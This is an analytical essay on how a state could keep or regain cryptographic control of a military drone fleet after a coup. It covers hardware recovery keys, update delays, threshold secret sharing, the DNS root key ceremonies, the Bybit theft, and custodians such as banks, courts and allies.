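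Designers can reduce the conflict but not remove it. Some processors can store several fixed key digests and let the owner disable one by burning another fuse. With four recovery keys, a force could use or lose three and still have one. A different recovery key must authorize burning the fuse, because a usurper who could burn fuses with the operational key would disable all four. A key that its holders may need only once or twice can also use a signature method whose security depends only on a hash function, the kind of calculation that produces digests. Cryptographers consider these methods a cautious choice for long-lived equipment.

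The message still has to reach the permanent program. In an ordinary device the firmware operates the radio, so a usurper's firmware could discard any recovery message. The device would need a separate input that the firmware cannot block, such as a socket connected directly to the permanent program. For a fleet spread over many bases, people with cables or fill devices would have to get to each base with the message, which is a separate problem.

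Somebody also has to choose the recovery key on the production line, and for imported equipment that could be a foreign manufacturer. Nobody can add fuses to a radio already in service, so a force that wanted fixed recovery keys would get them only as it bought new equipment or replaced circuit boards.

### Making the usurper wait

A delay is easier to add, because it needs only a firmware change. Suppose the model fleet's drones hold any new top-level key, recovery key or firmware for 30 days if only the operational key has signed it. An instruction signed with the recovery key takes effect at once and cancels whatever is waiting. When the usurper sends an update at 01:00 on the first night, the drones store it without applying it. The custodians who sign at noon would have been 11 hours too late for 900 drones without the delay, but now have 30 days to reach them.

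The usurper can still command the fleet during the delay, because the operational authority's certificates still work. The delay also slows legitimate changes. If someone steals the operational key in peacetime, or engineers find a dangerous fault in the firmware, the office cannot wait a month and would have to ask the recovery custodians to approve the change. If the custodians signed every urgent repair, they would use the recovery key regularly, and it would lose much of the safety that comes from keeping it locked away.

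A drone also has to know when 30 days have passed. If it has no reliable clock, a usurper who could send it a false date might end the wait in a minute. Designers could have the drone count its hours of operation instead, which nobody can speed up from outside. But 30 days is 720 hours, and a drone that runs for two hours a day would take 360 days to count them. The lawful custodians would have nearly a year to respond, but a routine key change in peacetime would take just as long.

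Even if a drone measures the delay correctly, the update will still take effect if the usurper can block the custodians' message for the whole period. A recovery key in hardware has no deadline, so the two methods would work well together. The delay would keep as many devices as possible from needing a visit, and the hardware key would be available for the rest.

Neither would permanently stop a usurper who has the drones in a hangar and technicians to work on them, because the technicians could replace the circuit boards that contain the fixed key. If ten technicians each replaced four boards a day, the 1,000 drones would take 25 working days and 1,000 new boards. The same usurper could overwrite an unprotected recovery key across the fleet with one radio message.

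## Can control of the keys be divided so that no faction holds it all?

A recovery key that the operational office can't overwrite would be a valuable target in a coup. If one custodian keeps it in one safe, a usurper who captures the custodian can put a new root key into every device, and a fire in the safe would leave the lawful side with no means of recovery. Spare copies protect against fire but give the usurper more chances to capture one. A threshold scheme reduces both risks by dividing control among n holders, so that any k of them can use the key together but fewer than k can't.

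### Splitting one secret

Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) describes a way to split a key into n shares so that any k of them rebuild it and k − 1 reveal nothing about it. The method works because k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1, just as two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola. The dealer, the person or machine that splits the key, chooses a random polynomial of that degree whose value at zero is the key. Each holder receives the polynomial's value at a different nonzero point.

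Suppose the key is the number 5, and any three of five holders should be able to rebuild it. The dealer picks 4 and 3 at random and forms the polynomial q(x) = 5 + 4x + 3x². The dealer divides each value of q(x) by the prime number 17 and keeps only the remainder.

| Holder | q(x) | Share (remainder after dividing by 17) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 25 | 8 |
| 3 | 44 | 10 |
| 4 | 69 | 1 |
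| 5 | 100 | 15 |

Holders 1, 2 and 3 rebuild the key by calculating 3 × 12 − 3 × 8 + 10 = 22 and taking the remainder after division by 17, which is 5. Each group of three holders has its own multipliers. Holders 1 and 2 alone can calculate only 3 × 12 − 3 × 8 = 12 and still need the third share, which could be any number from 0 to 16. Each possibility would give a different key, so the two have learned nothing about the key, and a faster computer would not help them. Real keys need a prime with dozens of digits, but the procedure is the same.

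Important people can receive several shares. In one of Shamir's examples, a company needs three shares to sign a cheque and gives its president three, so the president can sign alone. Gorbachev's house arrest in 1991 is a reason not to give a head of state enough shares to act alone, because whoever detains the leader could seize them.

### Signing without assembling the key

Under Shamir's scheme, the key has to be reassembled each time something is signed. Shamir describes a cheque-signing machine that accepts any three executives' cards, makes a temporary copy of the key and later destroys it. If a usurper's technicians altered the machine to keep the copy, the usurper could sign without the holders from then on.

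Threshold signatures let several holders, each with a share of a private key, sign together without ever assembling the key on one machine. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies one method. In the first round, each participating holder commits to fresh random numbers. In the second, each uses their share to compute part of a signature, and a coordinator combines the parts into a single signature that a drone can verify with one public key.

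A simpler alternative is to store several public keys in each device and have it count valid signatures from different holders, as The Update Framework does. Each holder generates their own key pair, so no key has to be split. Holders can sign days apart and without contacting each other, which would help if some of them were in hiding. This also works with hash-based signatures, which suit long-lived recovery keys but are hard for a group to compute jointly. Investigators can later see whose keys approved the order, whereas a FROST signature looks the same whichever holders took part.

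The drawback is that replacing a holder means changing the list in every device. With threshold signatures, the holders can redistribute their shares without changing the devices.

### Making and refreshing the shares

A dealer who splits a key has seen all of it and could keep a copy. The holders can do without a dealer if each of them contributes part of the key. Suppose three holders want a key that any two of them can use, again with remainders after division by 17:

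1. Each holder secretly chooses a polynomial. They choose 4 + 2x, 9 + 5x and 3 + x.
2. Each holder sends the others the values of that polynomial at their numbers. Holder 1 ends up with 6, 14 and 4.
3. Each holder adds up the values. Holder 1's share is 24, which leaves 7.

The key is 4 + 9 + 3 = 16, but none of the holders has calculated it. A dishonest holder could send inconsistent values, so practical protocols also require the holders to publish commitments that the others can check.

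Shares can leak over time, since a group planning a coup might bribe one holder this year and another the next. Shamir suggests frequently changing all the shares by choosing a new polynomial with the same value at zero. In the five-holder example, the new polynomial could be 5 + 2x + x², which gives holder 3 the share 3 instead of 10. If the plotters combine the old shares of holders 1 and 2 with the new share of holder 3, they get 15 instead of the key, 5. The holders must destroy their old shares, because any three from the same set still rebuild the key.

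Refreshing the shares protects against a faction that collects them slowly, but not against one that seizes enough of them in a single night of arrests. After the arrests, if the usurper has captured fewer than k shares and at least k holders remain free, the free holders can still use refreshing to issue themselves new shares and exclude the captured ones.

### How many shares can a usurper hold?

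Suppose a usurper captures c of the n shares, through arrests, bribery or the holders' own sympathies, and the remaining holders stay free and loyal. Two conditions have to hold for lawful control to survive:

- The usurper cannot sign, which requires c < k.
- The lawful holders can still sign, which requires n − c ≥ k.

Together they require c < k ≤ n − c, which is possible only if c is less than half of n. Better cryptography cannot remove this limit, because a device can only count shares and cannot identify which group is lawful.

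For an odd number of holders, the best threshold is a bare majority. Shamir recommends n = 2k − 1, where n is the number of holders and k is the number of shares needed to recover the key. A four-of-seven scheme, for instance, tolerates three captured shares. Adding an eighth holder would not raise that limit, because the captured shares must be fewer than half the total.

If the usurper captures three or four of seven shares, a threshold of three lets both sides sign, and they can race to reach the devices. With a threshold of five, neither side can sign.

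A usurper who already runs the operational keys may only need to block a recovery, which takes n − k + 1 shares, or three when n is seven and k is five. Shamir presents this veto as a feature because it lets a large enough minority stop the rest from acting. After a coup, however, the usurper could control that minority. A high threshold, though seemingly cautious, would then make it easier for the usurper to block the recovery.

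A holder who destroys their share before being arrested keeps it from the usurper, but the lawful side loses it too. Suppose there are seven holders and signing requires four shares. If soldiers arrest four holders but one destroys her share first, the usurper gets three shares, the lawful side has three, and neither can sign.

Suppose each of seven holders has a 20 per cent chance of being captured, independently of the others. The chance of exactly c captures is the number of ways to pick c holders from seven, multiplied by 0.2^c × 0.8^(7 − c).

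| Shares needed (k) | Usurper can sign | Lawful holders cannot sign |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.8% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 14.8% |
| 7 | 0.001% | 79.0% |

With a single custodian, the chance that the usurper can sign and the chance that recovery fails would both be 20 per cent. Requiring four of seven custodians reduces both to 3.3 per cent. The two chances are equal because both events happen when four or more custodians are captured. Requiring five makes it much harder for the usurper to sign but more than quadruples the risk that recovery fails.

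Requiring every holder's part of a key is risky even without an enemy. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to annul its election. According to the association's explanation, reproduced in Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025), three trustees each held part of the key for decrypting the result, all three parts were necessary, and one trustee irretrievably lost his. The association decided to repeat the vote so that any two of the three parts would be enough.

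Adding holders reduces the risk further, as long as each is more likely than not to stay free. Going from seven holders to 15, with a threshold of eight, cuts the usurper's chance of capturing enough of them from 3.3 to 0.4 per cent. But if each holder had a 60 per cent chance of capture, the same change would raise the usurper's chance from 71 to 79 per cent.

### Holders who fall together

These percentages assume that losses are independent, which is reasonable for lost smart cards and house fires but poor for a coup. Plotters will look for a way to capture several holders at once. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized the chief of the General Staff and his deputy at the same headquarters on the same evening.

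Suppose four of the seven holders are officers in the same service and do whatever their commander does. The commander has a 20 per cent chance of joining the coup, and the other three holders each have an independent 20 per cent chance of capture. Each holder's individual risk is still 20 per cent, but with a threshold of four the usurper now gains control 20 per cent of the time, the same as with a single custodian. Raising the threshold to five lowers that to 9.8 per cent, but recovery then fails 20.6 per cent of the time.

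Counting independent groups therefore makes more sense than counting people. If the seven holders belonged to three groups of two, two and three, a threshold of four would survive the loss of any one group but not of any two. If each group had a 20 per cent chance of falling as a whole, the usurper would gain control 10.4 per cent of the time, about three times as often as with seven independent holders.

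Holders who work in different offices can still belong to the same group. They may live in one city that the usurper's troops can surround, or hear the news from one broadcaster. They may keep their shares in the same model of device, which one supplier can update. A court order or an emergency decree could bind all of them at once. Whether institutions are independent enough of each other is as much a political question as a technical one.

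### The internet's root signing key

The best-known working arrangement of this kind protects the root key of the Domain Name System. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, contracts Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) to operate the key. The key is stored at two sites in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant machines that sign without releasing the private key. In 2026, key ceremonies took place at the eastern site in Culpeper, Virginia, on 30 April (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremony 61*, 2026) and at the western site in El Segundo, California, on 12 August (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremony 62*, 2026).

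Twenty-one people from outside the organizations that run the DNS root zone share control of its signing key. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists them by name and country: seven cryptographic officers for each of two sites and seven recovery key share holders. Only one of the 14 officers is from the United States, and the others come from countries including Zimbabwe, Chile, Sri Lanka, Iceland and Tanzania. Nobody directly affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, may serve.

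IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets two thresholds. Activating a module takes three of the site's seven officers. Restoring the master key that encrypts the root key's backups takes any five of its seven shares. A module generates this master key internally and splits it into the shares. The module therefore acts as the dealer, and the shareholders have to trust that it kept no hidden copy and that nobody had tampered with it.

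According to *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, each officer brings a key that opens a safe-deposit box at the site, not a part of the root key. The box contains the credentials for the module. A recovery holder keeps a smart card elsewhere, proves once a year that it is still safe, and travels to a ceremony about every five years to test or update it. In a serious emergency, PTI would expect to hold a ceremony 48 to 72 hours after announcing it. That is quick for volunteers on several continents, but much slower than the usurper in the model fleet, who needed only one hour to send an update.

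ICANN's *Inside the Room* says ceremonies typically take place four times a year. PTI publishes the script, logs and camera footage. At the August ceremony, the participants signed the key that Verisign would use in the last quarter of 2026 and destroyed two old modules. The logs also list separate signing runs for going ahead with a planned change of root key, backing out of it, and extending the existing phase.

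The new root key has been signing since 11 October 2026, and IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* schedules the old key's revocation for 11 January 2027. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, relays ICANN's announcement that the switch was completed as planned, although ICANN was assessing reports that some systems were affected.

The thresholds are less strict than they look, because PTI has to keep the internet's root working even if the officers can't come. No signature from the root key may be valid for more than 21 days, so someone has to keep supplying new ones. ICANN says the COVID-19 pandemic forced remote-only attendance for a time. When officers can't attend, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) lets them send their box keys ahead by courier. If they can't do that and signatures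 are about to expire, staff may drill open the boxes on camera.

Whoever controls the building and has cooperative technical staff could therefore probably use the root key without any officer's consent. Both buildings are in the United States, so having officers in many countries protects more against secret collusion than against a government that seizes the sites. The filming and the outside witnesses would make misuse conspicuous, but a usurper who had already announced a takeover might not care. The recovery cards are kept outside the sites, which makes them harder to seize, but the backups they unlock are inside.

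*Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a diagram that the US Commerce Department published in 2008, would have divided control more deeply by giving several separate operators each a share of the root key itself. A military recovery key could follow that model more easily than the internet's root key could. It wouldn't be used daily, so its owners wouldn't need an emergency way to bypass the threshold, and they could keep the shares and the signing equipment in different places. They would have to accept that the key would be unusable if too many holders were missing.

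### Bybit, 2025

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, without stealing any signing keys. The FBI blamed North Korea. Bybit kept the money in an account that required three signatures. *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in the Oman Observer, says that the chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives had to approve what looked like a routine transfer between Bybit's own accounts. About half an hour after Zhou signed, the chief financial officer called to say the money was gone.

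The executives had used software from a supplier called Safe to view and approve transfers. Bybit said its forensic review traced the breach to the stolen credentials of a Safe developer. The intruders changed the software so that it displayed the expected transfer but sent the signers' hardware devices a different request, which gave the intruders control of the account. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* summarises Zhou's own account that he signed last and did not check the details on his device. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* also reports that the signers approved the transaction without fully verifying it on their devices.

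All the signers were free, loyal and in possession of their keys, so c in the derivation was zero, yet the attackers got the three signatures they needed. The signers were independent of each other but relied on the same software to see what they were signing, so one compromise affected them all.

Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, show why the switch would have been easy to miss, though more careful signers might have caught it. Even a device that displayed the request would have shown part of it as code that people can't easily interpret, and Bybit had intentionally approved a similar-looking transaction the month before. They suggest that a simpler account, built only for the transfers Bybit needed, would have allowed clearer displays, and that an independent service checking each request against fixed rules might have stopped the theft.

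Both suggestions also apply to a recovery key. If the key can authorise only the replacement of a root key, as in the protocol by Housley and colleagues, its holders can't unknowingly approve anything else. They could also inspect each request on equipment that comes from different suppliers and is maintained separately from the key infrastructure.

The key holders would still have to judge whose root key they were installing. If officials who had joined a coup sent them a "routine renewal" containing the usurper's key, every screen would display the request correctly, so the display alone would not expose the fraud. Each holder would therefore have to check the new key's digest with the lawful authority through an out-of-band channel before signing.

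## Who outside the usurper's reach could hold a recovery key?

To check a new root key with the lawful authority, the holders of a recovery key must know which authority is lawful and be free to contact it. Officers who share a headquarters may not meet either condition. Six kinds of institution outside the operational chain of command could hold shares of the key instead. The ratings in the table are rough judgements, based partly on how such bodies have behaved in past crises.

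| Candidate | Exposure to coercion | Speed | Lawful standing to say who commands | Leverage in ordinary times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | High if the holders are in one city | Hours, if members can meet | Strong until its term ends | Moderate |
| Constitutional court | High, with few judges to arrest | Hours for an emergency order, months for a full hearing | Strong | Low |
| Regional governments | Low in a federation, high where the centre appoints governors | About a day | Weak | Moderate, or high if a region wants independence |
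| Separate armed service | Low, but it may join the coup | Under an hour | None | Very high |
| Ally | Very low | Days, if its leaders want to act | None, unless a treaty grants it | Very high |
| International body | Low | Months, or a quick refusal | Only what a treaty grants | Low |

### Bodies inside the state

An elected legislature could hold a share of the recovery key. Many constitutions let the legislature remove a president, so it has a strong claim to say who governs. It can also act quickly, as South Korea's did in ending martial law in 2024. But troops can surround the building where its members meet, and a majority may support the usurper. If the speaker alone held the legislature's share, the usurper could capture it with one arrest. If members of several parties in different regions held it together, they would be harder to round up, but they might be unable to hold a vote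 on what to sign.

A constitutional court already decides disputes about who holds office, and it commands no troops, so giving it a recovery key would not make an existing force more dangerous. But the court is small. A usurper can detain a dozen judges in a night, or replace them and obtain a ruling that is valid in form. Judges also normally wait for someone to bring a case and then hear both sides. They could issue an emergency order within hours, but they would have little evidence to base it on.

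For courts and every other institution on the list, the scheme's designers have to decide whether a key share belongs to an office or to a person. A usurper's appointees would inherit shares that belong to the office, but if shares belong to the person, a judge whom the state lawfully dismissed for corruption could still sign. One compromise is to make a successor's key valid only 90 days after the appointment and keep the predecessor's key valid until then. A usurper's new judges couldn't use their keys immediately, but a judge dismissed for corruption would keep some power for three months.

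Governors in a federation have their own elections, police and offices, often hundreds of kilometres apart, so a usurper would have to seize many places at once. But few constitutions give a province any say over the armed forces, and governors could use a veto to bargain for money or autonomy. Each region's share of the key should therefore be too small to block a recovery alone. Governors add little protection where the president appoints them, because a usurper who takes the presidency can dismiss them.

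A separate armed service has guards, duty officers and its own radios, so it could probably sign faster than any civilian body. But an officer who signs a recovery order chooses who will command the other services, whereas the Soviet service chiefs of 1991 only had to refuse an order. No officer has the lawful authority to make that choice, and a service with that power would be well placed to stage its own coup. It would be safer for a navy to guard and transport the signing equipment while civilians held the key shares.

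### When two governments claim one bank account

Foreign banks have faced a similar choice for decades. Many states keep part of their reserves abroad, and after a coup the bank holding them has to decide whose instructions to follow. Congress wrote a rule for this in April 1941. According to the Federal Reserve's *Section 25B. Jurisdiction of suits*, a Federal Reserve bank that pays out a foreign state's property is safe from later claims if three conditions hold:

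1. The bank holds the property for a state that the United States recognises, or for that state's central bank.
2. A representative whom the Secretary of State recognises as accredited to the United States gives the Secretary the name of a person with authority over the property.
3. The Secretary accepts that person's authority and certifies it to the bank.

The law then "conclusively" presumes that a payment on that person's order is lawful. The same rule covers insured commercial banks.

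This works like a chain of certificates with the Secretary of State at the root. The bank's staff only have to check that the Secretary has certified a name, not interpret a foreign constitution. But the second condition gives no independent evidence when two ambassadors claim to represent the same state, because the Secretary also chooses which of them to recognise.

**Venezuela.** President Trump recognised Juan Guaidó, the head of Venezuela's National Assembly, as interim president on 23 January 2019, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Supports the Venezuelan People's Efforts to Restore Democracy*. Two days later, while Nicolás Maduro still governed in Caracas, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo certified under section 25B that Guaidó could receive and control Venezuelan property at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and other insured banks, as UNIAN (2019) reported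 from a State Department statement.

The State Department explained its reasons in a March 2026 letter, which Shanmugam (2026), a lawyer in a dispute over Venezuelan bonds, submitted to a US appeals court. The department wrote that Maduro had organised a fraudulent election in 2018 and that the Assembly elected in 2015 had invoked the constitution to declare the presidency vacant. The Assembly voted to remove Guaidó in December 2022, and Washington then recognised the Assembly itself as the country's last democratic institution.

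In January 2026 US forces captured Maduro. In March the United States recognised Delcy Rodríguez, who had been his vice-president, as "sole Head of State, able to take action on behalf of Venezuela". The department cites the Venezuelan constitution as the reason for its 2019 decision, but for 2026 it cites the policy goal of a phased and peaceful transition to an elected government. The two decisions are hard to reconcile as readings of the constitution, because recognising Guaidó in 2019 depended on Maduro not being president, and in that case Rodríguez had no vice-presidency from which to succeed him.

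*The US Has Recognized Delcy Rodríguez. What Now?* (Caracas Chronicles, 2026) reports that most Venezuelan lawyers consider her illegitimate. Their view doesn't matter under American law because, the article explains, only the US president can grant recognition and the courts follow that decision. A custodian under section 25B therefore learns whom Washington recognises, who may not be the person Venezuelan law entitles to govern.

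Losing recognition also quickly weakened the 2015 Assembly. Days after the change, Shanmugam argued that the Assembly no longer spoke for Venezuela and that the court should give its views little or no weight. The Assembly had still been filing in the country's name about ten years after its election. A legislature that holds a recovery key in exile would face the same difficulty, because the longer a usurper lasts, the older the legislature's mandate becomes and the easier it is for a foreign government to stop recognizing it.

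The process has been much slower in London. The Bank of England has withheld about 31 tonnes of Venezuelan gold since early 2019, when Britain backed Guaidó. English courts, like American ones, follow the executive on recognition, yet Guaidó never received the gold either. *Venezuela seeks to transfer disputed UK gold reserves to New York*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, said the Bank would not act without a further court order on who had authority over the account. The British foreign office said that it was not a party to the case and that the Bank and the courts were independent of it. The report also cited a Financial Times story that Rodríguez's government and the opposition were close to a deal to move the gold to New York. In late November, Cedar News' *Venezuela's 31 tonnes of gold are worth over $4 billion* (2026) still said that none of it could be released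 without a court order.

Myanmar's army took power on 1 February 2021, installed a new governor at the central bank and detained the reformist deputy governor. Three days later somebody tried to move about $1 billion out of the central bank's account in New York. Free Malaysia Today's *US blocked Myanmar junta attempt to empty US$1 bil Fed account* (2021), another Reuters report, relies on three unnamed people, one of them a US official, for what happened next. Checks that predated the coup blocked the transfer automatically. American officials then delayed their approval until 11 February, when an executive order gave them legal authority to hold the money indefinitely.

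The new governor controlled the real central bank, as a usurper might control a real certificate authority, so a check on the account holder's identity alone might well have let the transfer through. One of the sources said that the transfer received extra scrutiny because Myanmar was on an international list of countries with weak controls on money laundering. If so, the transfer was first held up for a reason unrelated to the coup. That delay gave the officials a week to decide, and an account without such a flag might have been emptied before they started.

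Myanmar's ousted politicians haven't received their country's $1 billion in reserves at the US Federal Reserve either. The Bangkok Post's *Myanmar exiles seek virtual currency backed by $1 billion at US Fed* quotes a member of their National Unity Government who did not expect the United States to release the money in the foreseeable future. The exiles hoped to count it as the reserves of a central bank they had yet to create. The Lowy Institute's *Myanmar's other war* (2025) described the reserves as still effectively frozen.

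### International bodies that avoid choosing

The UN regularly has to decide who speaks for a state, because each member may send only one delegation to the General Assembly. A Credentials Committee of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, examines rival claims. The committee may have little written evidence. For Afghanistan in 2022, it had two letters naming different people, according to Editorji's *UNGA postpones decision on Afghanistan, Myanmar assembly seat* (2022).

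In 2021 Myanmar's junta and the Taliban, who had seized Kabul that August, asked to replace their countries' UN envoys. UN News' *General Assembly defers decision on Afghanistan and Myanmar seats* reports that the Credentials Committee deferred both decisions, ten months after the coup in Myanmar, and that the Assembly agreed without a vote. A year later the committee deferred both decisions again, along with a dispute over Libya's seat, according to the Cyprus Mail's *U.N. shelves bid by Afghan Taliban, Myanmar junta for representation* (2022). The record of the General Assembly's *Report of the Credentials Committee* (2025) still lists Myanmar and Afghanistan among its subjects.

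Deferral leaves the sitting envoys in place. When the Taliban first ruled Afghanistan, from 1996 to 2001, the ambassador of the government they had toppled kept the seat in this way (Euronews, 2021). Governments that disagree on other matters can therefore keep a usurper out without saying who is lawful.

ICANN has avoided political choices more openly. On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Fedorov (2022), a deputy prime minister of Ukraine, asked it for sanctions against Russia. According to Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine's request to cut Russia off*, Ukraine wanted ICANN to revoke Russia's national domains, such as .ru, have the security certificates for sites in those domains revoked, and shut down the root servers in Russia. Göran Marby, ICANN's chief executive, refused on 2 March, writing that ICANN had no authority to impose sanctions and could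 not act against a country on its own initiative.

Marby didn't have to choose between rival governments, because nobody disputed who governed Russia, but his reasons would also matter after a coup. In ICANN's *Reply to the Deputy Prime Minister, Minister of Digital Transformation of Ukraine*, he described the organisation's role in national domains as mainly "validating requests that come from within the respective country". Foreign enemies would find it hard to misuse a key custodian that followed the same rule. But after a takeover, the official who normally sends requests from within the country may work for the usurper, while the lawful ministers may be sending theirs from abroad.

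| Case | Who decided | On what basis | How fast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela's US accounts, 2019 | President and Secretary of State | A disputed election and the Assembly's declaration | Two days from recognition to certification | Guaidó gained authority over the accounts |
| US recognition of Rodríguez, 2026 | President | The aim of a managed transition | About two months after Maduro's capture | Authority passed to her |
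| Venezuela's gold in London | British government on recognition, courts on the account | Recognition of Guaidó, then rival claims | No release in more than seven years | The gold stays where it is |
| Myanmar's US reserves, 2021 | Automatic checks, officials, then the president | Existing safeguards, then the coup | Blocked at once, legal order a week later | Neither side has the money |
| Russian domains, 2022 | ICANN's chief executive | ICANN's own policies | Two days | Refusal |
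| Myanmar's UN seat, 2021 | Credentials Committee and General Assembly | Competing claims | Ten months to the first deferral | The old envoy stays |

In most of these cases, the custodian found it easier to withhold something than to hand it over. Withholding money or a seat can help a lawful government, because the usurper needs the custodian's agreement to get it. But a usurper who already commands the devices benefits from every day the custodian withholds a recovery key.

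Suppose the model fleet had the 30-day delay on new keys. If a custodian acted within ten days, the time between Myanmar's coup and the executive order, 20 days would remain to reach the drones. A custodian who took as long as the UN would act about nine months after the delay ended. A recovery key fixed in hardware would still work then, but the usurper would have commanded the fleet in the meantime.

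### Hosted nuclear weapons

The closest military precedent for an outside keyholder is the arrangement for American nuclear weapons on allied soil. By 1960 some of these weapons were mounted on allied aircraft, and members of Congress who toured the bases worried that a few American sentries could not stop an ally from using them. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for the weapons assigned to NATO in Europe. These are coded locks built into the weapon that prevent anyone without the code from arming it in the normal way. The United States keeps the codes, and its troops guard the bombs.

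The July 2016 coup attempt in Turkey strained this arrangement. Analysts outside government estimated that about 50 American bombs were stored in underground vaults at Incirlik, an air base in southern Turkey that both countries used. Tanker aircraft supporting the plotters had taken off from the base. The Turkish government closed the surrounding airspace, cut the base's outside power and arrested its Turkish commander. American forces there relied on generators for about a week.

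There is no public evidence that anyone tried to reach the bombs. But the journalist Eric Schlosser warned in The New Yorker that the locks would only delay people with enough time, tools and training. The following month, the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, concluded that nobody could say whether the United States would have kept control of the weapons in a long civil conflict.

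The codes were safe from Turkish plotters because American officials held them and could withhold them by doing nothing, without judging who lawfully governed Turkey. A foreign custodian of a recovery key would have to make that judgment, sign a message and get it into the country. The United States also owned the bombs and had soldiers beside them. An ally that held the recovery key to another state's drones would normally neither own the drones nor have soldiers beside them, and could not stop the usurper's technicians from replacing the circuit boards.

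### The dispute over a foreign holder

Supporters of a foreign holder can point to Myanmar, where the generals controlled the country's central bank but had no power to arrest people in New York. In a small country whose parliament, court and army headquarters are within a few kilometres of each other, a usurper may be able to seize every group that could hold the key domestically in one night.

Opponents can reply that this protection makes the state permanently dependent on its ally. Venezuela is again an example. The Rio Times' *US-Run Account Props Up Venezuela's Bolívar* (November 2026) described a US-run account through which $12.26 billion of Venezuelan oil money had passed, most of it to support the currency. In its letter recognising Rodríguez, the State Department added that Washington would "continue to closely scrutinize" transactions with her government. An ally with a full recovery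 key would have a similar hold over a state's weapons, and might not need to use the key to influence the state's decisions. A government that wanted to buy another country's aircraft, or to send troops where the ally objected, would know that the ally could install a new root key in its fleet. Domestic custodians could also deliberately abuse a key, but a legislature or court at least answers to the same constitution as the forces.

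The ally may also recognise the wrong side. If the United States had held a recovery key for Venezuela's forces in 2019, it could have transferred technical command to Guaidó, who controlled few troops. Maduro's officers would still have held the bases, and an office abroad might have controlled the machines they could no longer command. In 2026 the same key could have gone to Rodríguez. The signatories of a letter published in May by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026) called her "a central figure" in Maduro's repressive regime and demanded a detailed justification for lifting sanctions on her. Even people in Washington disagreed about whether the recognised leader deserved support.

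Both objections are strongest against an ally that can act alone. In a scheme with seven shares and a threshold of four, an ally with one share could neither install a root key nor block one, but its share could substitute for that of a domestic holder whom the usurper had arrested. Two or three unrelated foreign holders would add more protection, but together they should have fewer shares than the threshold. Otherwise they could change who commands the forces without any domestic consent.

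A treaty could also settle in advance what counts as a valid request. It might oblige the foreign custodian to sign a new root key within 48 hours if at least two of three domestic bodies (the legislature's leaders, the constitutional court and a majority of governors) ask for the same key. The custodian would then have to establish who was calling and whether they were speaking freely, which is still hard but a narrower task than interpreting another country's constitution. Under section 25B, by contrast, the foreign government decides after the crisis has begun whose word to accept.

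The ally's government could still order its custodian to ignore the treaty, and the drones would not detect the breach. The rule also fails if a usurper controls two of the three bodies, or if the lawful ones disagree. If a parliament has removed a president and the court rules the vote void, the governors decide. If they are evenly split, the treaty gives the custodian no instruction, so the forces keep their current root key and whoever runs it stays in control of it.

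## How could a recovery order reach forces whose networks the usurper runs?

Once enough custodians have signed a new root key, any drone with the matching recovery key can verify it. The custodians still have to get the signed key to the drones. The usurper can't forge it, but can block it on the military network.

The custodians can send a signed recovery order by routes they don't trust, such as a foreign broadcaster or an amateur with a transmitter, because the signature is equally good evidence whether the order arrives by satellite, on a memory stick or as digits read out on the radio. They can use several routes at once, and the order doesn't have to be secret. A shared radio key is harder to deliver, because anyone who intercepts it can use it. A trusted courier has to carry it, or the custodians have to encrypt it under a key that the recipient already has and the usurper does not.

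### Comparing the routes

No published plan compares routes for this purpose, so the entries below are inferred from how each kind of link works.

| Route | Who can stop it | Likely speed | What the receiving unit needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state's own satellites | Whoever runs the control centre | Hours | Equipment that is switched on and built to look for the message |
| An ally's satellites or radio relay | The ally, or a jammer near the unit | Hours, once the ally agrees | A receiver for the ally's signal |
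| Shortwave radio from abroad | A jammer near the unit | Minutes to hours | A shortwave radio and somebody to enter the digits |
| Courier with a fill device | Guards and roadblocks | Days | Physical access to each device |

The speed also depends on the length of the message. With a compact modern signature, a new root key and its proof might fit into 200 bytes, or 482 decimal digits, which an announcer could read at one digit a second in about eight minutes. The hash-based signatures that suit long-lived recovery keys are much longer. A message of 8,000 bytes would take more than five hours at that rate, and a crew would probably make a mistake copying its 19,000 digits. Sending it by shortwave would then require a data signal and a receiver that could decode it.

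Intelligence services have used shortwave in this way for decades. Numbers stations, some of which still operate, read out strings of digits that only someone with the matching key can decode. The sender needs no cooperation from the listener's country. A cheap radio is enough, like the transistor set on which the relief crew for Gorbachev's terminal heard the news in 1991. But few drones have a shortwave receiver, so this route mostly reaches people, who must then be willing to load the message.

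### GPS as a key broadcast

The best evidence that a broadcast can rekey forces on a large scale comes from the Global Positioning System. Military GPS receivers need secret keys to use encrypted signals that resist jamming and false positions. For most of the system's history, somebody had to carry a loading device to every receiver. *Over-the-Air Distribution (OTAD) Update*, a US Air Force briefing (Tyley, 2015), describes how the satellites can instead send users their next key, encrypted, in the navigation message. In late 2010 the Air Force broadcast a coalition key from all the satellites for about 28 days. Continuous broadcasts of American keys began in March 2011.

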